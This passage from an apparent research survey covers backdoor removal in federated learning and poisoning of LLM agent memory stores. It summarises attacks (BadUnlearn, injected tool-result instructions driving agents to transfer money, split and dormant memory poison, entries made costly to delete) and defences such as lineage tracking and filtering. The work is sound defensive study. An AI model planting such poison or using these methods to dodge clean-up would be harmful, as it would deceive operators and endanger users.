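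Several later methods search for the backdoor instead of starting from a list. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) describes training a second model to learn the backdoor well and the ordinary task badly. Poisoned examples can then be identified by this model's small errors on them, although its errors are also small on some clean examples. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) applies a similar idea to text. It treats small, tight clusters of training examples as suspect and estimates the trigger from words that are unusually common in them. Its experiments measure only the combined result of detection and repair, so they don't show how much poison the clustering missed.

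Other methods need no poisoned examples. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) trains a small set of added parameters to send triggered inputs back to their correct class, and falls back on a short period of clean training if the trigger covers the whole image. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) also considers a defender who doesn't know the trigger and has only a small clean dataset. These methods require training data or clean data, but a federated server often has neither.

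### Missed clients that attack the recovery

A missed malicious client leaves its old poison in the model and can also attack the recovery. Under FedRecover, the remaining clients send real updates in about one round in nine, and under full retraining they send them in every round. Wang and colleagues introduced an attack called BadUnlearn in 2025, alongside the MNIST tests of stored updates described earlier. In this attack, malicious clients use those rounds to send updates designed to pull the rebuilt model back towards the poisoned one.

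In the experiments, 20 of 100 clients attacked during training, and the server identified and removed exactly those 20. Of the 80 clients that remained, 16 attacked only during the recovery, so even a perfect detector would have missed them during training.

The table shows test error after a Trim attack during training. Wang and colleagues propose UnlearnGuard, a defence with two versions, one that checks distance and one that checks direction.

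| Aggregation rule | Poisoned model | FedRecover, no further attack | FedRecover, BadUnlearn | UnlearnGuard (distance), BadUnlearn | UnlearnGuard (direction), BadUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Median | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Trimmed-mean | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

BadUnlearn almost completely undid FedRecover's recovery. Repeating the Trim attack during recovery had little effect by comparison, with errors of 0.06, 0.15 and 0.16. FedRecover can therefore withstand some missed attackers if they keep using their old attack, but not if they adapt to the recovery. Even when the attackers knew neither the honest clients' updates nor the aggregation rule, FedRecover's errors were still between 0.22 and 0.38.

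The backdoor results are similar under FedAvg. The poisoned model had an attack success rate of 0.99, FedRecover cut it to zero, and BadUnlearn brought it back to 0.98. Under Median and Trimmed-mean, the success rate was only 0.01 in the poisoned models, so the attackers had practically no backdoor to restore, and it was at most 0.03 after BadUnlearn.

Recovery can even make the model worse if the aggregation rule had already blocked most of the original attack. With FLAME as the aggregation rule, the model's error was 0.06 after the Trim attack, and FedRecover under BadUnlearn raised it to 0.21.

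A few false updates may have such a large effect because FedRecover uses each update a client sends to estimate that client's later ones, so one false update could distort several rounds. The server could keep attackers out of the recovery by using only stored updates, but the resulting model is nearly useless. Retraining from scratch doesn't obviously solve the problem, because missed clients can attack that too.

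### Checking estimates against stored updates

UnlearnGuard estimates updates as FedRecover does, but compares each estimate with the updates that the client sent in the corresponding rounds of the original training. The distance version accepts an estimate ḡ if

max ‖ḡ − g̃(t₁)‖ ≤ max ‖g̃(t₂) − g̃(t₃)‖

where g̃(t₁), g̃(t₂) and g̃(t₃) are stored updates from the current round and the few rounds before it. The estimate must be no further from any stored update than the two most distant stored updates are from each other. Suppose a client's stored values for one parameter are 3, 4 and 5, which gives a limit of 2. An estimate of 4.5 passes, because it is at most 1.5 away from any of them, but an estimate of 6 is 3 away from the lowest and fails. When an estimate fails, the server asks the client for a real update.

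An attacker can evade a distance check by using small updates. The direction version therefore checks whether the estimate points the same way as the stored updates, then rescales it to their median length. Under BadUnlearn, this version had the lowest errors of the three methods in the table, close to the 0.05 to 0.07 that retraining achieved with no attack during recovery.

The check can also reject a correct estimate, because honest updates on a clean model may differ from those computed on a poisoned one. In the earlier one-parameter example, honest clients sent gradients of 3 and 1.5 after the attack, but on a clean model the second would have been −2.5. A server that compared −2.5 with only those two stored values would reject it and contact the client. If the client were honest, it would send the correct gradient and the recovery would just take longer, but a malicious client would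 get another chance to interfere.

UnlearnGuard's success probably depends on the 16 attackers having been honest during the original training. Their stored updates were therefore clean, and estimates close to those updates would do little harm. If a client had poisoned the original training and escaped detection, its stored updates would be malicious, and the check would favour estimates that resemble them.

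UnlearnGuard's theorem doesn't cover that case, because it assumes the server detected every malicious client during training. It gives the same limit on the distance from a retrained model as FedRecover's theorem, again for smooth, strongly convex error functions. The proof also treats every update a client actually sends during recovery as its true gradient, so it doesn't cover updates that an attacker makes up. The evidence that UnlearnGuard withstands BadUnlearn is therefore experimental, and all of it comes from MNIST.

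### Making removal expensive

An attacker may also try to make the clean-up slow. *Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, 2022) demonstrated this on certified unlearning, which guarantees that the repaired model is statistically close to a retrained one. Like the backdoor in *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors*, this attack causes harm through the removal procedure.

The attacked method handles each deletion request with a quick approximate update and keeps a running upper bound on the accumulated error. When that bound passes a set value, the operator must retrain from scratch. The attacker contributes slightly altered data whose removal will raise the bound sharply, then requests its deletion. The model's accuracy hardly changes, so the operator has little reason to suspect anything beforehand.

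In one test, a model had to tell handwritten 3s from 8s. The operator could process an average of 132 deletion requests before having to retrain with ordinary data, but only about eight with the attacker's data. If retraining takes 1,000 times as long as a quick update, roughly the ratio Marchant and colleagues cite, the average time per deletion rises about thirteenfold. Across four datasets, the attack cut the number of requests between retrainings by 67% to 94%. The attack worked about as well when the attacker had only similar data instead of the operator's own.

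These experiments used only logistic regression, a simple model for which the guarantee is available. But FedRecover and UnlearnGuard also do extra work when an estimate looks wrong, so a missed client might be able to slow them down in a similar way. A method with a fixed running time would avoid the delay, although Marchant and colleagues warn that the attacker's data might then prevent proper erasure or leave the model in an unpredictable state.

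## What happens to poisoned text entries over time and after deletion (2025 to 2026)

A backdoor in a federated model may fade because honest updates change the same parameters. A lesson store keeps each entry separately, so adding an honest lesson usually leaves a malicious one unchanged. Some memory software rewrites or merges old entries when it detects a contradiction, but it often misses contradictions. A poisoned entry can still lose influence without being changed, because an agent reads only the few entries that its search returns, and honest entries may displace the poisoned one from those results.

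### How honest entries crowd out a poisoned one

A search typically returns only the k entries most similar to the current request. Suppose k is 5 and L1, the shop's false refund lesson, scores 0.80 for similarity to a typical refund request. If three honest entries score higher, L1 ranks fourth and the agent still reads it. If honest agents then add two lessons that score 0.85, L1 drops to sixth and the agent no longer sees it. L1 comes back when one of the five entries above it expires or a request matches L1 more closely.

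*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in five open-source memory systems. In each run, an agent used one memory across a series of separate tasks involving office files, travel, banking and team chat. The researchers added malicious text once, to the result of a tool call in the first task. One text was meant to make the agent transfer $10 to a particular account, and another to make it recommend a particular hotel. The researchers then counted how often later searches returned the malicious content and how often the agent did what the attacker wanted.

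Each of the 31 task series ran both with an empty memory and with one that already held an average of 48 sessions of ordinary conversation. All figures are percentages of the tasks that came after the poisoning.

| Memory system | Search returned the poison, empty memory | With honest history | Agent acted on it, empty memory | With honest history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70.0 | 38.0 | 8.2 | 4.7 |
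| Graphiti | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Letta | 55.7 | 7.9 | 14.3 | 0.0 |
| mem0 | 38.0 | 19.4 | 6.4 | 2.6 |
| Memora | 74.4 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 5.3 |

The honest history weakened the attack on every system, but it did not keep the poison out of the store. Four systems stored it in more than 95% of runs with or without the history, and mem0 stored it in just under half. On A-MEM and Memora, when searches returned the poison, agents acted on it in 11% to 12% of tasks with or without the history, so the honest entries helped only by keeping the poison out of the prompt more often.

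The attack also affected more runs than the low rates per task suggest, which matters because a single action, such as a bank transfer, may be enough to do harm. With Memora and an honest history, the agent acted on the poison in only 5.3% of later tasks, but at least once in 45% of runs.

Letta gave the most extreme results because it includes a small block of core memory in every prompt, so poison in that block reaches the agent without having to be retrieved by a search. When the memory started empty, Letta's attack rate stayed at around 15% even more than 30 tasks after the poisoning. When the memory already held honest conversations, the poison rarely lasted. Yang and colleagues suggest that the existing content influenced what Letta promoted to the core block. Core memory can therefore protect an agent or repeatedly expose it to a malicious instruction, depending on which content arrived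 first.

In this comparison, the honest history was already in the store when the poison was added, so the results don't show that a poisoned entry fades as honest work accumulates after it. The longer runs that started with an empty memory give some evidence of fading, because attack rates on the other four systems fell as more tasks followed the poisoning. But only six of the 31 series continued for more than 30 tasks after the poisoning, so the late figures come from a different mix of tasks than the early ones.

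*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested poisoned entries among 50, 200 and 500 other records in the memory systems mem0 and MemGPT. Going from 50 to 500 records reduced the share of poisoned answers by 11 to 25 percentage points, but 39% to 44% of answers were still poisoned. Accuracy without any attack also fell by 1.4 to 7.6 points, presumably because the extra records crowded out useful memories as well as poisoned ones.

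The search method mattered about as much as the size of the store. With 500 records in mem0, around 40% of answers were poisoned when the search combined keywords and meaning, and about 21% when it used meaning alone. Searching by meaning alone also improved accuracy when there was no attack, so an operator may gain more from improving the search than from adding records.

### How a crowded-out entry comes back

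A poisoned entry can reach the agent without appearing among the top search results. Memora stores short facts, each linked to a fuller record of the session it came from. In one run that Yang and colleagues traced, a search returned 12 facts, none of which contained the malicious content. Memora then followed the links and added seven session records to the prompt, including a poisoned one that was linked to a harmless fact. An operator who checks only the top search results would miss this route.

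Agents can also write the poison into new entries. Yang and colleagues call it persistence when a search returns an entry from the poisoned session, and propagation when it returns a later entry that carries the poison. They measured both in runs with only one kind of task, using attack texts that an LLM had refined for each memory system. Among the tasks in which a search returned the poison, the share in which it returned at least one later copy ranged from 37% on Graphiti to 63% on A-MEM. If an operator had deleted only the original entries just before those tasks, the searches would probably still have returned the copies.

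With ordinary attack texts, later copies appeared in 18% to 40% of such tasks. The refined texts were also more likely to make agents act. Yang and colleagues suggest that repeating an instruction across several entries can make it look like an established requirement. A later copy may also match future requests better than the original, because an agent wrote it while working on a similar task.

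### Repeated experience, and judging entries by their results

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* that when a new task closely resembles the one in a retrieved record, the agent's output often closely resembles the recorded output. This tendency, which they call experience-following, allows errors to build up because an agent that copies a flawed result may save its own result as a new record.

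In the shop, a request for a $300 refund looks much like the $320 one in L2, so the next agent will probably pay it without an identity check and may record another quick success. Each such record takes a place that a sound entry might have had. Honest agents can therefore reinforce a poisoned lesson as well as displace it.

Xiong and colleagues also point to a possible remedy, since the results of later tasks already provide information about the quality of the entries that agents used. Memory Worth, a score proposed in 2026, uses these results to suppress entries. It can suppress a malicious entry that nobody has recognised as malicious, as long as the tasks that use it keep going wrong.

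A successful attack may look like a good outcome. Suppose the shop scores each entry by the share of its tasks that end without a complaint. Agents retrieve L1 for 40 refunds, and two turn out to be fraudulent, so L1 scores 95%. They retrieve the honest rule about identity checks for another 40 refunds, and six customers complain about the delay, so that rule scores 85%. Suppressing the lower-scoring entry would hide the honest rule. Xiong and colleagues similarly warn that some apparently correct executions are misleading as experience.

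Scores based on outcomes have two other weaknesses. If an agent retrieves five entries for a task that fails, the result alone doesn't show which entry was responsible. And a malicious instruction that applies only in rare situations can build up a good score before it does any harm. Suppression still helps against lessons that fail often and visibly, but it leaves them in the store.

### Removing bad content without losing good content

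Deleting a poisoned entry should be more reliable than waiting for agents to stop reading it, but deletion can fail in three ways. Agents may still retrieve the entry if the system only marks it as invalid, copies of its content may survive elsewhere, and the clean-up may also remove legitimate content. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurements of this last problem.

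The researchers wrote 310 cases based on ordinary work, such as preparing a volunteer roster or sharing smart-home data with a repair service. They ran every case in 24 configurations, combining two agent programs (OpenClaw and Hermes), four kinds of memory and three LLMs. The agent encountered malicious content during a normal task, for example in a file or a message. If it saved the content, the researchers made two copies of the poisoned store.

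An agent received one copy with a later task in which the malicious content could cause harm. It received the other with a general request to check its memory against the official documents in its workspace and correct or delete only unsafe content. The request did not identify the malicious entry.

On average, the malicious content persisted in 84.2% of cases. In 50.3% of all cases, the agent later recalled it, followed it and caused the specified harm. Selective repair succeeded in 56.1% of the cases where the content had persisted, meaning the agent removed or neutralised it and kept every required honest entry.

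Chen, Xie and colleagues tested these two requirements separately by comparing the store before and after the clean-up. The removal test required that no entry still presented the malicious content as valid guidance. The preservation test required that the store still contain the meaning of every required honest memory, although the wording could change. Agents passed the removal test in 86.3% of poisoned cases and the preservation test in only 62.5%. From these figures, the four possible outcomes are:

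| Outcome of the clean-up | Share of poisoned cases (%) |
|---|---|
| Malicious content gone, all required honest content kept | 56.1 |
| Malicious content gone, some honest content lost | 30.2 |
| Malicious content still there, all required honest content kept | 6.4 |
| Malicious content still there, some honest content lost | 7.3 |

An agent that emptied the store would pass the removal test but fail the preservation test. Losing even one required memory is enough to fail. If an agent has an independent 95% chance of keeping each of nine required memories, it keeps all nine only 63% of the time. The stores also contained honest information on the same subject as the malicious content, which makes it easy to delete too much. In the shop, deleting all of L3 removes the advice on quick refunds but also the advice on courier delays.

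The results varied widely between configurations. With A-MEM as the memory and GPT-5.5 as the model, selective repair succeeded in 93.3% of poisoned cases under OpenClaw but only 24.0% under Hermes. The two programs use different software to connect to A-MEM, so the memory product alone is a poor guide to how well an agent can clean its memory. Each case ran only once per configuration, and an LLM judged most of the outcomes. The LLM agreed with two human annotators on about 91% and 92% of a sample.

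The average of 56.1% is probably optimistic for an attack discovered late. The clean-up started from the store as it was right after the poisoning, before agents could derive anything from the malicious content in later tasks. The agent also had official documents to help it identify the false content. An operator who finds L1 after several weeks has more entries to repair and may not have a document that contradicts each one.

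### Revoked entries that agents still retrieve

An agent could pass MemSecBench's removal test by marking the malicious entry as invalid but keeping it in the store, which is called soft revocation. This preserves a history for auditors and makes mistakes easy to reverse, but it protects agents only if searches exclude the marked entries.

Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested this on five memory systems in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, using old company policies rather than attacks. In a typical scenario, the store held an old rule that let one reviewer approve a software release and a newer rule that forbade it. An agent received the search results for an ordinary question and chose between a safe and an unsafe action. They tested nine models on nine scenarios, with ten trials of each combination.

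The researchers loaded the policies in two ways. In one, they wrote the old policy already marked as revoked. In the other, they supplied plain text announcing the change and left the system to mark the old policy itself.

| System | Old policy already marked | Change announced in plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Graphiti | Returned it, ranked first | Marked it in 4 of 9 scenarios |
| mem0 | Left it out by default, but returned it, ranked first, after one setting was changed | Never marked it |
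| langmem and cognee | Kept no copy of it | Never marked it |
| Zep | Could not accept a policy already marked | Marked it in 6 of 9 scenarios, but did not show the mark to the application |

When Graphiti and the altered mem0 returned the marked policy, agents took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials, even though the search also returned the new policy. The applications passed only the text of each entry to the model, without the mark, so both policies looked equally valid. Telling the model to ignore outdated facts lowered the rate only to 37.2%, because the text still didn't show which facts were outdated. Filtering out marked entries before the model read them lowered the rate to zero.

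The danger also depended on the agent's other instructions. Agents took the unsafe action in 81.0% of trials when their general instructions contained no rule against it, and in 12.9% when the instructions included one. The two groups of trials used different scenarios, so the difference is not due to the rule alone.

These figures may not apply directly to attacks, because a newer policy contradicts the old one, while there might be no honest entry to contradict a malicious one. The scenario closest to an attack was a stored instruction to grant someone access, which agents followed in 115 of 180 trials. The technical weakness is the same, because a search that ignores revocation marks will return a revoked entry no matter who wrote it.

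Shen and colleagues also built a guard that can work without marks. If two entries on the same subject contradict each other, it withholds the older one. On the altered mem0 with unmarked policies, the guard reduced unsafe actions to zero but withheld 6 of 24 current facts. Favouring newer entries could also help an attacker. L1 is newer than the shop's genuine policy on identity checks, so if the store contains both, the guard might hide the policy and keep L1.

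Even a perfect filter removes only marked entries. In a further experiment on Graphiti, the researchers took 356 runs in which an agent had followed the old policy and saved the decision from each as an ordinary, unmarked entry. They then gave related tasks to new agents, with the old policy filtered out. The filter did not remove the unmarked decisions, and the new agents took the unsafe action in 72% to 83% of runs. When Graphiti instead processed the decisions in its usual way, it kept only 43 of 358 and marked 21 of those as superseded. With the filter on, the unsafe rate was then 7.5% to 12.8%.

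A second agent that reads the same store also provides little protection. After one agent had taken the unsafe action and recorded its decision, a second agent was asked which action the policy required, and it chose the same action in 96% of runs. Without the recorded decision, it still did so in 82% of runs. When the filter was applied to every agent's search, no agent took the unsafe action.

### Summaries that outlive the deleted text

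Deleting an entry completely still leaves summaries such as L3 in place. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, measured this with secret codes such as "XQ7-VIOLET-3829". They planted the codes in chat histories, had a model summarise each session, and then deleted the codes only from the original text. When they questioned the agent, it still revealed codes from the summaries in 21% of instances with one model and 22% with another, about the same as when they deleted nothing.

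They also tried three methods that changed the summaries as well. One wrote new summaries from the cleaned text, one deleted the codes everywhere, and one replaced them with a redaction marker. All three reduced the rate to zero, so the choice of method made no difference in this test as long as it reached every summary.

The figure is only roughly 20% because most of the summaries had already dropped the code, though all of the summaries survived. Models tend to leave random strings out of a summary, but a lesson such as "small refunds need no identity check" is easy to keep in other words. Results from one model in the same study give some support for this. Its recall of facts that could be paraphrased was 44% from the original text and 43% from short summaries, while its recall of exact strings fell from 40% to 37%, and to 32% with single-sentence summaries. A poisoned lesson might therefore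 survive in summaries more often than these codes did.

It would also be harder to find. A program can search every summary for an exact code, but L2 shares little wording with L1. To write a new summary from clean text, the operator must also know which sources the old one used. The deletion test covered only 50 chat histories and the summaries made directly from them, not entries derived from those summaries.

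### When deleting the known entries is enough

*MemPoison*, by Gao and colleagues, provides the best evidence that deletion can work. It contains 1,227 cases at three levels of difficulty. In the simplest, one entry contains the whole malicious message, such as a false address for a company's server. In the next, the attacker splits the message among several entries that look harmless separately. In the hardest, an instruction stays inactive until a particular situation arises, such as an instruction to send the attacker a hidden copy of the month-end report when it is prepared.

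The researchers took cases in which the agent had given the answer the attacker wanted, and deleted all the entries known to carry the poison. They then reran the search, so that other entries could replace the deleted ones, and asked the same question.

| Type of attack | Poisoned answers that became clean after deletion (%) |
|---|---|
| Whole message in one entry | 96.4 |
| Message split among several entries | 90.5 |
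| Instruction that waits for a particular situation | 93.1 |

Most of the remaining answers probably did not follow the attacker either. In a related test, the researchers removed the poison from the search results without searching again, and at most 3% of answers still matched the attacker's target, while others were mixed or unclear. A backdoor in a model's parameters can leave traces that are hard to detect, but an agent with unchanged parameters cannot access a deleted entry unless its content also exists elsewhere.

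These results are compatible with the much lower repair rate in *MemSecBench*. Gao and colleagues knew which entries were malicious and deleted only those. The agents in *MemSecBench* had to find the malicious content themselves and could damage legitimate entries in the process. The *MemPoison* test therefore measures what deletion achieves after someone has correctly identified the poisoned entries, not how often an operator could identify them.

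Finding all the poisoned text matters most when the attacker has split the message into pieces. Gao and colleagues scored how closely each answer matched the one the attacker wanted, and compared removing one piece with removing two. Their averages imply that removing one piece lowered the score by about two thirds as much as removing both. An operator who finds only part of a split message may therefore see a clear improvement and wrongly conclude the problem is solved.

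The test also counted only cases in which the agent had stored the poison, retrieved it and given a poisoned answer. It left out poisoned entries that other entries had crowded out of the results for the researchers' question, but that the agent might retrieve for a different one.

For late discovery, the test's most important omission is that no other agents read the poisoned entries, acted on them and wrote lessons of their own. The test went straight from the poisoning to the question that triggered it, with no honest sessions in between. If one malicious message produced several entries when the system first stored it, the researchers treated them all as known poison. In the shop, the equivalent would be deleting L1 before any agent had used it to write L2.

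## Recording what each lesson was derived from (2026)

Once agents have written L2, L3 and L4, the operator needs a lineage graph to find them all quickly. Several designs from 2026 build one as the agents write. They differ in which links they include, which affects how much poison a clean-up misses and how much legitimate work it destroys.

### Why a signature is not enough

A simpler safeguard is to have every writer sign its entries with a secret key, so that nobody can add an entry under another writer's name. This keeps outsiders from inserting text directly, but it doesn't help with L2, which passes on the content of L1 under a valid signature. An honest agent wrote L2, signed it with its own key and truthfully described how the $320 refund went.

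In the hardest test in *Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026), the attacker puts suggestive material in a document that the agent will read, and the agent turns it into a harmful entry through ordinary summarising. A signature on that entry identifies its writer but not what the writer had read.

Honest clients in federated learning are in a similar position. After a poisoned round, they send authentic updates computed from a poisoned model, and this forward coupling makes simple subtraction fail. Every client starts from the whole shared model, so each later update depends on all the earlier ones, and recording these links would not narrow down the damage. An agent, by contrast, reads only a few entries before it writes a new one. Much of a lesson store may therefore not depend on L1, even indirectly, and a good record can identify those entries.

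The store has to make this record when it saves the lesson, because the text alone may not reveal its origin later. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes three ways an attacker can disguise that origin. The agent may paraphrase a web page into its own note, a trusted tool may return text that the attacker supplied, or the attacker may plant several entries that appear to confirm one another. In Louck's example, a web page tells the agent to send the customer list to a certain address whenever someone mentions backups. The agent saves this in its own words and acts on it weeks later, when nothing in the note shows that it came from the web.

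### Two rules for listing parents

A derived entry's parents are the entries and messages it came from. Ameur and colleagues compare two rules for listing them. The sound rule lists everything in the writer's context: the new messages, any earlier messages the software shows the model, and every entry the search returned. The attributed rule lists only what seems to have influenced the text. In their experiments, it picks the three items in the context whose numerical representations are closest to the new entry's.

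The sound rule requires no judgement about influence, since the software only has to record what it puts into the prompt. Ameur and colleagues added it to mem0 with about 140 lines of code. But the software needs access to the whole prompt, so the record will be incomplete if an agent reads the store through another tool.

In the shop, the two rules could easily record different parents for L3. The agent that wrote this weekly summary had L2 and a dozen unpoisoned entries in its context. The sound rule records all 13 as parents. The attributed rule records three, and L2 may not be among them, since most of the summary is about couriers and duplicate orders. If L2 is left out, L3 and L4 appear unrelated to L1.

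Ameur and colleagues saw this kind of failure in practice. They planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in ten long conversations and had a 7-billion-parameter model write memories from them. In one version, the model summarised whole sessions and also read earlier memories. In the other, it extracted facts from four messages at a time and read nothing else. They then erased the messages containing the secrets and checked what a thief with all the files and current keys could still learn.

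| What the system erased | Secrets exposed, whole sessions (of 71) | Secrets exposed, four messages at a time (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the original messages | 67 | 69 |
| Messages and descendants, attributed rule | 13 | 0 |
| Messages and descendants, sound rule | 0 | 0 |

In the 13 cases that the attributed rule missed, the surviving text revealed the subject of the secret, for example that someone had a new door code, but not the code itself. This is a fairly small leak of private data, but a poisoned lesson does its harm through its general meaning, so a surviving paraphrase could be as dangerous as the original.

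### What the sound rule guarantees

Ameur and colleagues prove that if the store uses the sound rule, no entry outside L1 and its descendants contains any information about L1's content. They call this result context confinement. It assumes that the text an agent writes depends only on its context, the model's weights and the random choices made during generation. It also assumes that the source entries are independent, so the content of one gives no information about the others.

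The proof takes the entries in the order in which they entered the store:

1. Any source entry other than L1 is independent of L1 by assumption.
2. Let d be a derived entry that is not a descendant of L1. None of its parents can be L1 or a descendant of L1, because d would then be a descendant too.
3. The sound rule lists everything in the context as a parent, so d's context contained only entries outside L1's lineage. They are all older than d, so the proof has already shown that they contain nothing about L1.
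4. The weights and the random choices don't depend on L1 either. The agent produced d from these and the context alone, so d contains nothing about L1.

The third step fails under the attributed rule, because L2 could have been in the context without appearing in the list.

Ameur and colleagues state three limits. First, erasing entries doesn't change the model's weights, so a model may still tend to pay small refunds without a check if it did so before. Second, other sources may independently carry the same information. If the attacker told the same lie in a second session, that session has its own source entry and descendants, which all remain after L1 is removed. Third, the proof doesn't cover copies that left the store before the removal, for example if a manager pasted L4 into a staff handbook.

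The assumption that sources are independent is also a strong one for a working business. When an agent follows L1 and pays a refund, the payment system may return a record that the refund went out without an identity check. The store would normally file this record as a source entry because it came from a tool, but its content depends on L1. Louck's design handles this by treating a tool's output as derived from whatever went into the call. No software can trace L1's influence in the same way when customers hear about the easy refunds and write in to ask for one.

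Removing every descendant of L1 also does not reproduce the store that would have existed without L1, because the part of L3 that came from honest contributions is missing until someone rebuilds it.

### What the guarantee costs

Under the sound rule, an entry survives a clean-up only if the operator removes none of the sources behind it. Let f be the number of source entries behind it, counting those it inherited through other entries. If the operator removes a random share p of all sources, the entry survives with probability of about

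(1 − p)^f

Suppose the operator removes 1% of the sources, and an entry survives only if all its sources remain. The store then loses about 4% of entries derived from four sources (1 − 0.99⁴) and about 73% of those derived from 130 (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

Entries often have as many as 130 sources behind them when agents write from earlier entries. If every agent reads five entries and none of their sources overlap, an entry has five sources in the first generation, 25 in the second and 125 in the third. The loss from removing 1% of the sources rises from 5% to 22% to 72%. In Ameur and colleagues' first experiment, the average derived entry had about 25 direct parents but came from 167 source messages.

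They tested the formula by erasing randomly chosen messages. The smaller model below has 1.5 billion parameters and wrote the memory for two conversations. The larger one has 7 billion parameters and wrote the memory for all ten.

| Model and amount of text per entry | Average sources behind an entry | Predicted loss at 1% (%) | Measured loss at 1% (%) | Measured loss at 10% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
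| Smaller, 2 messages | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 18.6 |
| Smaller, 4 messages | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 33.0 |
| Smaller, 8 messages | 7.0 | 6.8 | 7.0 | 51.7 |
| Smaller, 16 messages | 11.7 | 11.0 | 12.0 | 66.8 |
| Smaller, whole session | 126.2 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 100.0 |
| Larger, 4 messages | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 32.7 |
| Larger, whole session | 181.5 | 77.2 | 73.0 | 99.6 |

The predictions are very close for short excerpts and slightly too high for whole sessions. The larger model's loss of 73.0% happens to match the calculation for 130 sources, but its entries had 181.5 sources on average, for which the formula gives 84%. That is too high because the number of sources varies widely between entries, and entries from early in a conversation have few sources and usually survive. Ameur and colleagues got 77.2% by applying the formula to each entry and averaging the results. The remaining four points may be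 chance, since they made only three random draws and entries that share a source disappear together.

Losing this many entries makes the agent noticeably worse. Ameur and colleagues scored its answers by how many words they shared with the correct ones, using only questions whose evidence had survived. When the larger model had summarised whole sessions, erasing 1% of the messages cut the score from 27.8 to 13.8. Summarising the affected sessions again brought the score back to 27.9, but 169 of the 272 sessions had to be redone.

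With four messages at a time, the score was 31.8 before erasure and 30.7 after. Ameur and colleagues therefore recommend giving the writer as little text as possible. This works well for personal facts such as a door code, but it is probably less useful for pooled lessons. A weekly summary like L3 is valuable because it combines many sessions, and no agent could write it from four messages. Existing software may show the writer more text than an operator expects. mem0 includes the last ten messages by default, and in a small trial with six messages, erasing two removed 10 of the 11 derived memories.

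### Why a widely read malicious entry can do worse

The formula applies to sources chosen at random, but an attacker has good reason to write an entry that agents will read often. In the experiment with 167 sources per entry, the smaller model wrote 967 derived entries from five conversations. Erasing a single message removed 58 of them on average, but erasing one of the most influential 5% of messages removed between 210 and 234. A conversation produced about 193 derived entries on average, so in these cases the agent probably lost almost everything it had written after the message.

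Suppose the shop's agents write 300 entries in the weeks after L1, and L1 appears in the search results for a third of the sessions that produced them. The sound rule counts at least 100 of those entries as descendants. Many may be about late parcels and contain none of L1's advice, but the rule can't distinguish them from L2.

An attacker could exploit this by writing an entry that matches nearly every request. The operator would then have to leave it in place or lose most of the store. This would resemble the attack by Marchant and colleagues, in which the attacker's data was harmless until the operator tried to remove it.

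The attributed rule usually affects far fewer messages. On the same data, a message had 2.5 descendants on average, and 95% of messages had three or fewer, but one had 166.

### Erasing a lineage by destroying one key

Ameur and colleagues' system, Linera, enforces the sound rule with encryption. It encrypts each derived entry with a key computed from the keys of all its parents and a value specific to that entry. The keys of source entries come from a master secret through a puncturable pseudorandom function, which lets the system permanently alter the secret so that it no longer produces one chosen key but still produces all the others. If the operator does this for L1, the keys for L2, L3 and L4 can't be computed either, so all four entries become unreadable in every copy, including old backups, without anyone having to find them. In a store of a million objects, a typical request took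 about 9 milliseconds. Ameur and colleagues designed Linera for privacy, where the goal is permanent erasure, so it is less suitable after a poisoning, when the operator may need the malicious text as evidence or may have blamed the wrong entry.

### When a shorter list of parents is enough

A shorter list may be enough if the aim is only to correct wrong conclusions. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this with an agent that answered yes-or-no questions about a fictional supply chain. Each run gave the agent 24 facts, six of them wrong. The agent stored its answers and used them to answer further questions. The researchers corrected each wrong fact 20 steps after it arrived.

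Chae and colleagues had an LLM list the entries that materially supported each answer, which is a form of the attributed rule. After a fact was corrected, only about a quarter of its descendants were wrong. Following the LLM's links reached at least 95% of these wrong answers for every chain length from one to five, although in five-step chains it reached only about half of all true descendants. Randomly chosen links, equal in number and accuracy, reached about two thirds of the wrong answers.

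Many conclusions have more support than they need. Suppose a refund requires either a receipt or a manager's approval, and the memory store contains both. The agent concludes that it can pay the refund and records only the receipt as the conclusion's parent. If the approval turns out to be false, the conclusion is still correct and needs no repair. If the receipt turns out to be false, the system follows the link from the receipt to the conclusion and works it out again.

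Chae and colleagues define a certificate as a set of parents that is enough to force the conclusion. They prove that recording one certificate for each entry keeps the whole store consistent with the corrected facts, provided the agent reasoned correctly each time. The system must also consult all the original parents when it rederives a conclusion, including those missing from the recorded links. In the example, it must still know that a manager's approval would have been enough.

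This result probably doesn't carry over to poisoned lessons. The answers in these tests followed fixed logical rules, whereas no rule connects L2 to L1. The LLM also looked for entries that supported an answer, which can miss a false memory that caused an answer without supporting it. Nobody tried to deceive the LLM that chose the links, as an attacker might. The saving also depends on redundancy. In a second test, where each answer depended on every step in a chain of lookups, nearly all the descendants needed repair.

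### MemLineage: weighted links and a gate

MemLineage, which Ouyang and Hou introduced in May 2026, lets the operator choose how strict the record should be. Each entry has a signature, a list of parents and a trust level, where 0 is trusted and 3 is external material such as a web page. Each link from a parent p to an entry c has a weight w(p, c) between 0 and 1 for how much the parent influenced the entry. The entry takes the worst trust level among its strongly linked parents:

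trust(c) = max{trust(p) : w(p, c) > τ}

The operator sets the threshold τ. The simplest version gives every item in the context a weight of 1, which is equivalent to the sound rule. A second LLM can instead score each parent's influence, which gives a graded version of the attributed rule. Suppose L1 has trust level 3, τ is 0.3, and the LLM gives the link from L1 to L2 a weight of 0.8. L2 then also has level 3. If the LLM gives L2 a weight of 0.1 as a parent of L3, which is below τ, L3 takes its level from the sound entries and appears trustworthy.

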